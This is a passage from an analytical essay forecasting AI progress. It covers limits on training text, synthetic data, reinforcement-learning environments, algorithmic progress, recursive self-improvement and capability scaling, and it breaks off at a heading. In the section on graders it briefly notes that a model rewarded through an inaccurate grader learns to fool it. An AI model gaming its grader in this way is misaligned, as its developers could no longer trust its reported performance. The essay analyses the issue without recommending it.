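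DeepSeek's model also suggests that demand for text can outpace compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. By the formula C = 6ND, with N as 49 billion, its pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4's three years earlier. Yet it was trained on about 670 tokens for each parameter in use, far more than the 20 in the Chinchilla rule. That comparison is rough, because the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. But if designs like this one become standard for the largest models, training could use up the available text well before runs reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

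### More human data

Companies could look for human text outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps might hold enough to bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. They doubt that this will happen, because using private messages would be a grave violation of privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and it is split among competing companies.

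Paying people to write would not supply enough text either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. A dataset of 300 trillion tokens that grows 2.4-fold in a year needs another 420 trillion tokens.

### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what a second or a tenth pass over the same text is worth. In one comparison they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical one for a single pass over 178 billion. The loss of the first was only 0.5% higher. They summarised their results in the formula

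D′ = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of different tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and D′ the amount of new text that would have taught the model as much. They found R* to be about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times, although each one costs as much compute as the first.

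Later experiments are less encouraging for large models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that beyond some point further passes make a model worse because it overfits, or memorises its training text. In its simplest form, their formula adds a penalty of P·R·N/U to the loss, where P is a constant, so the damage from each pass doubles if the model is twice as large or has half as much text. For a budget of 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained both models, and the larger one predicted text better.

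Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, likewise found that R*, the most that repetition can add, falls as models grow. By their fitted formula, repetition can add at most the equivalent of four more datasets of the same size for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only about 0.6 of a dataset for a model with 70 billion parameters. However, the 70-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, and the formula already looks too pessimistic at 8.7 billion parameters. By the formula, the four passes in the 2023 comparison were worth only 2.7 times the original text, which should have raised the model's loss by more than the 0.5% observed.

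Kim and colleagues asked how much a developer could get from a fixed amount of text, in their case 200 million tokens, with unlimited compute. With the usual methods, more passes over the text and larger models soon led to overfitting. They prevented this with weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small, at up to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. A single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit, so a company would not need to run the whole group. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

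Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, but the estimated stock is 1.5 million times as large as the 200 million tokens. The problem has become a research field of its own. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark called slowrun, which allows 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute.

The table shows how much time each gain would buy if datasets otherwise grew 2.4-fold a year.

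| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding computer code (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 2-fold | 9.5 months |
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 3.7-fold | 1.5 years |
| Weight decay and averaged models (Kim and colleagues) | 5.2-fold | 1.9 years |
| Unlimited passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 16-fold | 3.2 years |

Each gain is available only once. The rows cannot be added together, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already counts repeated passes and Kim and colleagues also repeated their text.

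### Text written by AI models

AI models can keep producing new text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. Whether such synthetic data can replace human text depends on what a model can learn from it.

The best-known warning is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in a 2023 paper and in *Nature* in 2024. A model trained on the output of an earlier model loses some information about the original human text, and over several generations the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. In a toy example, each generation draws 100 numbers from the one before and learns only their average and variance. A finite sample tends to miss the extremes, so on average the variance shrinks by 1% per generation and halves after 69. If a tenth of each sample still comes from the original source, the variance stays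 above 90% of its starting value however many generations follow.

Villalobos and colleagues cite several teams, including Shumailov's, whose experiments with real models also found that mixing human and generated data reduces model collapse. Model collapse is therefore mainly a reason not to discard human text. It could still happen by accident as generated pages fill the web. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated text out of its web data, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

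However, avoiding collapse is not enough to extend the stock of data. According to the summary by Qin and colleagues, rewriting web pages in a more structured style made training three times faster in one study, and mixing in about 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times faster in another. Reaching the same result faster saves compute, but the resource running out is data. In their own experiments, rewritten text helped more than repetition only for very small models, and they predict that it will not help models above 7 billion parameters. I would not put much weight on that prediction, because the model that did the rewriting had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger model could probably learn little from its output.

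Companies can also train a model on data generated by a stronger one. The Fortune article *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. This helps companies catch up, but the company with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

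### Tasks with checkable answers

Training on generated data can make a model better than the people or models it learned from, if something outside the model checks the data. The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, could learn from games against itself. Villalobos and colleagues write that generated data has also worked in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or run a program.

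Reinforcement learning uses such checks to train models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then teaching a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek trained the specialists with Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. This method requires an environment, which consists of a task, the software in which to carry it out, and a grader, but no human example of a good answer.

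Environments wear out in a way that text does not. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. With k attempts and a success rate p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, but only 8% when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. As a model improves, a task is therefore too hard at first, then useful for a while, and then too easy. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, developers have to double the length of their training tasks just as often. That is hard, as METR found when its tasks became too short to measure the best models.

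Hard tasks also need better graders. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers. If a model solves half of its tasks, about 5% of the answers it gets rewarded for are wrong. If it solves only 1%, that share rises to 83%, and training mostly teaches it to fool the grader. A program's tests or a proof checker can be accurate enough to avoid this. For an essay, a business plan or a medical judgement, the grader is usually a slow human or an error-prone model. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether the success of synthetic data would carry over to such fields.

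Developers make environments to order, so their supply is limited less by an existing stock than by how many good ones people can build and check in a year. AI models may speed up this work, but a model that writes both the task and the grader can pass its own errors on to its successor.

### Data as fossil fuel

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that the industry had reached "peak data". He called data the fossil fuel of AI because there is only one internet, and he predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end. He also said existing data could still take AI further, as Low (2024) reports.

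Pre-training has not ended. DeepSeek more than doubled its dataset after the talk, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI attributes part of the improvement to design changes that make scaling about 2.5 times more efficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026). The comparison with fuel is also misleading in one respect, because The Decoder pointed out that data, unlike oil, can be copied, so there is no reason to expect the decline that follows a peak in oil production.

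Sutskever was right, however, that companies would change how they train. As far as outsiders can tell, they moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning before running out of text. The largest disclosed datasets are about an eighth of the central estimate of the stock of human text, or a third of its lower bound. Filtering and repetition postponed the limit on human text, and reinforcement learning has made that limit less important, but training now also depends on environments and graders.

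The evidence for that last step is indirect because the leading companies disclose little, but dataset sizes will soon provide a test. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 in 2025 would become 300 trillion by late 2027. If the best models of that year still train on 30 to 40 trillion tokens, the stock of human text will have stopped being the relevant limit before anyone used it up.

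## Estimating how long algorithms can keep improving

A company with no more chips or text than last year can still train a better model if it finds a better method. Algorithmic progress is the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so a company that doubles its compute and halves the amount needed for a given result quadruples its effective compute. Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data, which they cannot separate from gains from better algorithms.

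Software improved quickly in older fields too. Katja Grace compared its progress with that of hardware over several decades in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her finding that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. She called these figures optimistic because people tend to notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

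### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The second method is to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from compute and release date. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later put many benchmarks on a single scale, now called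 the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated a faster fall, though one broadly consistent with earlier estimates.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. It tracks how the least compute used to reach a given score on an index of benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2025. Across score levels, the median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

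| Source | Performance held fixed | Models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | accuracy in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| MIRI | score on an index of benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

MIRI's figures are higher partly because they include post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which measures of training compute leave out. Newer developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Catch-up progress measures how little compute a developer needs to repeat what someone else has already done. One way to reduce that compute is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early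 example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The developer of the best model has no better model to imitate, so its own progress can be much slower than 16-fold a year.

Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Estimates for pre-training ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some were fitted to only a few models, and his own study had falsely assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. A simple comparison supports the lower part of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about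 as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scored far better on a general-knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that the two models don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Growing compute may also have produced much of the measured progress.

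Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without each of the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions saved less than half of the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

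They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, the design behind today's models, look at all the words in a passage together. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule, a better balance between model size and data, reduced it another 3.7-fold, and all other changes only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, with the first two making up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

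If a method's advantage grows with scale, a company can record steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose that a new method is f times as efficient as an old one, with

f(C) = k·C^s

where C is training compute and k and s are constants. When compute grows by a factor G each year, f grows by a factor G^s. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and developers use the same kind of transformer throughout. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises by 63% a year. Measured against a slightly simpler transformer, it does not rise at all, because the newer one is always twice as efficient.

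The 63% implies that s is about 0.35. If spending on chips could grow only as fast as the economy, compute would grow about 1.37-fold a year, and the measured efficiency gain would drop from 63% to about 12%. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent would underestimate the slowdown. Slower compute growth might also delay new discoveries. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some inventions help little or even reduce performance until models are large, so a researcher without a large computer could easily discard them.

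There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP to runs of more than 10^22. They found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They did not test better data or reinforcement learning, and their account stops in 2023. Ho adds that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks improvements in data probably explain this better than scale does.

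Researchers may also have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have large computers. Gundlach and colleagues' result would then reflect what researchers looked for more than what they could have found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in a lasting compute shortage, researchers would instead look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how far this would make up for the shortage, because the leading companies have never had to work with a fixed amount of compute for long.

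### The distance to the best possible software

Algorithmic progress must have a limit, because no program will ever let a pocket calculator think like an expert. The most detailed estimate of that limit is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They estimate that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, its software could still become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient.

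The first part of the estimate compares how efficiently that AI and a person learn. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the AI takes 10^28 operations to train, a person learns 10,000 times more efficiently. Because both numbers are uncertain, Forethought uses a range of 100 to a million for this ratio.

The second part is an estimate of how much more efficient than a person a learner could be. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second, so by the Chinchilla rule it is far too large for the amount of data it receives. The other factors are rougher guesses.

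| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| Learning only what is relevant | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

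Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives nearly 10^14. Forethought considered the high total extreme and suspected double counting, so it reduced that total to 10^10. Combining the resulting range with the gap between the AI and a person gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The low end of this range requires every factor to apply and to multiply fully with the others. Gundlach and colleagues found that even well-tested improvements yielded only a 7.9-fold gain together, instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. The Chinchilla rule comes from artificial networks and may not hold for brains. Forethought itself calls the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty and notes that the largest documented gain over a few years is about a hundredfold. A limit only two or three orders of magnitude away is hard to rule out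 on this evidence.

The time needed to reach the ceiling is less uncertain than the ceiling's height. Software improving threefold a year would take about 13 years to improve by six orders of magnitude and 34 years to improve by sixteen. At tenfold a year, it would take 6 and 16 years. These figures are upper bounds on how long each rate of improvement could last if the ceiling were at that height.

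Individual components can reach their limits much sooner. If a program already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. When two steps of training both take time, perfecting one doesn't shorten the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which it quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding. Further gains then depend on progress elsewhere.

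### The return on research

Keeping algorithmic progress steady has taken a rapidly growing research effort. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, and that can't continue for long with human researchers. After that, the research effort could keep growing at this pace only if AI systems did the research. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key issue as how much a machine gains by using its added intelligence to improve itself further, since a smarter machine also faces harder problems.

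Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model of research, r equals λ/β, so Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the US economy. With human researchers, any positive r allows steady growth as long as research effort keeps growing.

Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies the effort. If an improvement lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, it doubles the research labour. Let A be the level of software and p the share of a doubling in labour that shows up as faster progress. Research labour is now proportional to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^p/A^β. The top of this fraction reflects the extra labour, and the bottom reflects the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems. With r = p/β, each doubling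 takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if r is below 1, they get longer.

The table's example uses Forethought's central figures. Software initially doubles every three months, full automation makes this eight times faster, and p is 0.3. A doubling here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, so it is a smaller step than doubling training efficiency.

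| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 11 months | 8.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.5 months | 3.3 months |

Even with r at 0.5, software becomes a thousand times better within a year. But by then each doubling takes three months again, as it did before automation, and later doublings take longer. With r at 2, growth is again hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity in just under four months, so the ceiling must stop the growth before then.

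At the ceiling, no amount of research improves the software, so r must be zero there. If it starts above 1, it has to pass through 1 on the way, and from that point progress slows. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling. It then reaches 1 after a fraction

1 − 1/r₀

of the doublings to the ceiling, where r₀ is its starting value. For an r₀ of 1.2 this is one sixth of the way. If the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude above the starting point, progress accelerates for less than two of them. For an r₀ of 3.6, it accelerates for almost three quarters of the way. The straight-line fall is only a convenient assumption, and r could stay high until shortly before the limit or drop long before it.

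### Whether the return is above or below one

Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate starts from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to 4 to include post-training. They reduce it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines for finding new methods, and to 1.2 because the returns will have fallen further by the time full automation arrives.

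The result is close enough to 1 that any of these steps could change the answer. The reduction from 3 to 1.7, which accounts for the scale effect, uses the ratio of two estimates of progress in image recognition (9/16). Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of language models grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The ratio of the logarithms of those growth rates is 0.44, and using it in place of 9/16 lowers r from 1.2 to about 0.9. However, Epoch AI points out that several estimates of r were based on software progress of only threefold a year, and that a faster rate would raise them.

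Forethought combined these ranges in a simulation with fixed compute. The simulation gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the exact numbers. They add that the simulation may be too optimistic because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

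### Experiments need computers

Researchers learn which methods work mainly by trying them, and trials take compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not the final training of released models. A million AI researchers sharing the existing computers may therefore spend most of their time waiting for compute.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Forethought assumes that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If AI supplies 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays the same, progress becomes about 15 times faster after allowing for duplicated work. Suppose instead that research effort is the harmonic mean of labour L and compute C, 2/(1/L + 1/C), with both starting at 1. The same 900-fold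 rise in labour then raises research effort from 1 to just under 2, and no further increase in labour could raise it past 2.

There is hardly any data to decide between these two cases. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies replace compute with labour, but the results were inconclusive. Forethought answers the objection mostly with researchers' opinions. In one set of interviews, researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by only 40%. In another, five researchers estimated that the 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 20. They expected AI to choose experiments better, run them at smaller scale and make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but five is a very small sample, and none of them has worked in a laboratory with that much labour.

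Human supervision may also hold back progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the whole process can become at most ten times faster if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed.

### Signs of a feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI research had already begun to accelerate itself. Automation need not be complete for this to happen. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if

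r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. It sets r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the index. Better algorithms can therefore sustain their own growth if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

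The observed gain was lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI made them four times as productive, a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raised research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, and it covers only the human part of research, not compute.

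This is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over the period, provided r is about 1. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute that coding agents use had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

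METR has measured the use of AI in research more directly, by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' curve resembles the growth spurt described above, but it comes from a single run, so it is only a first indication.

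Evidence from the companies is mixed. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. Anthropic also compared people with its models on decisions about what to do next in a research project. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing much slower progress on real research than METR's tasks suggest.

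Staff surveys don't help much in deciding between these readings. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, METR doubted such evidence because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

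So far outsiders see little of that evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing data are insufficient to forecast automated research, and that most public knowledge comes from patchy, voluntary releases. The most useful missing figure may be how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. If they published this, Cunningham and colleagues could replace their assumption about research effort with a measurement. A better but harder test would be to give randomly chosen teams a newer model and measure how much more they achieve.

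## Turning limits on inputs into a forecast of AI capabilities

Slower growth in compute, data or algorithms would slow AI progress, but the size of the slowdown depends on how strongly capabilities respond to these inputs. A forecaster also has to choose a unit for measuring capabilities, because the same models improve linearly on one widely used scale and exponentially on another.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

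Ho and colleagues calculated the Epoch Capabilities Index from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Unlike the score on a single benchmark, the index can keep rising as people add harder benchmarks.

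The index has no natural zero or unit. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a year earlier, scores 130 on the current scale. As with temperatures in Celsius, only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period. The two findings agree, because Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the horizon fairly well through the formula

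h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes and C on the original scale. Since C is in the exponent, every gain of the same size multiplies the horizon by the same factor. On the current scale, about 4.5 points double it. A rise of 14 points a year therefore corresponds to a doubling every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update.

The same forecast can seem much larger on one scale than on another. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every seven months until 2030, and concluded that AI would then be roughly 200 times more capable than GPT-5. By the conversion above, a horizon 200 times longer corresponds to a gain of about 34 points on the index, less than one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

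Neither scale is the true measure of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all such measures track something related to capability, but equal steps on them need not be equal steps in capability. Taking the time horizon as a literal measure, for example, gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

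The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures had sped up, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, had not. The three that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields that suit reinforcement learning best. Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests, because the benchmarks added around 2024 separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks did.

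### Steady gains from exponentially growing inputs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. The Chinchilla formula for loss is one example. In such laws, each tenfold increase in compute produces the same improvement, whether from one unit to ten or from a thousand to ten thousand.

Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the index. For models trained in the same way,

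C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute, b reflects the quality of the algorithms, and k is about 0.17 on the original scale. Ten times as much compute then adds about 9 points on the current scale. Fivefold growth in compute adds a little over 6 points a year, and they estimate that better algorithms add about 7 more. The second figure could be anywhere from 2 to 12, because k differed between the three families of models they used.

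Ord regards such returns as poor. His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, from Forethought, discusses a chart on which a reasoning model's accuracy in competition mathematics rises in a straight line. The axis for compute is logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the last. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he concludes that gains of this kind are "naturally time-limited", because the inputs cannot keep growing exponentially.

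The same returns look much better when measured by time horizon, because a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon instead of adding to it. Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which they say could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. Ord's conclusion about time holds on either scale. If effective compute grows more slowly, the index gains fewer points a year and the horizon takes longer to double.

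### A worked forecast

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or by 1.18 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every four months while this growth lasts.

Now let the growth of compute fall to 1.4-fold a year, roughly what remains once spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or by 0.62 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude still brings as many doublings of the horizon as before, the new doubling time is

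4 × log 15/log 4.2

or about 7.5 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to longer tasks, counts a working month as 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, so it would take about 25.5 months instead of 13.5.

Algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate, however, because researchers need compute for their experiments and because some methods improve results only at large scale. In the extreme case, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, and algorithms improve only 1.26-fold a year.

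| Case | Growth in effective compute, orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1.18 | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 0.62 | 7.5 months | 25.5 months |
| Half of algorithmic progress slows with compute | 0.43 | 11 months | 3 years |
| All of it slows with compute | 0.25 | 19 months | 5.4 years |

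The doubling time therefore depends more on how closely algorithmic progress follows compute than on the exact rate of either. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, and this progress does not depend on compute, the doubling time rises only to about 6 months. If it depends completely on compute, the rate of algorithmic progress makes no difference and the doubling time is again 19 months. In the example, algorithms supply 41% of the growth in effective compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to them, with a range of 31% to 71%.

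The date of the slowdown also matters. If it starts a year from now, the horizon will have reached 128 hours by then, and it will reach a working month less than two months late, even if algorithms are unaffected throughout. It will reach a working year of 2,000 hours 14 months late. The starting horizon matters less than the doubling time. From 40 hours, roughly METR's reading in November, reaching a working month takes 8 months without a slowdown and 16 months in the second case.

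All these figures depend on the assumption that capability will rise with effective compute as it did before, whether the gain comes from chips or algorithms. Ord argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models think for longer, which costs more every time someone uses them. If he is right, training compute alone would be a poor guide to further progress.

The meaning of a one-month horizon is also uncertain. METR's old task set stopped at 30 hours, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that difficulty need not keep rising with length as it did over shorter tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, explains why on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A team can usefully divide up a month-long software project, but not an hour of debugging. Similarly, a school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks rather than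 one long one. If most long projects can be divided like this, AI agents that reliably handle two weeks of work might manage much larger projects with little further improvement. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

### A published model of a compute slowdown

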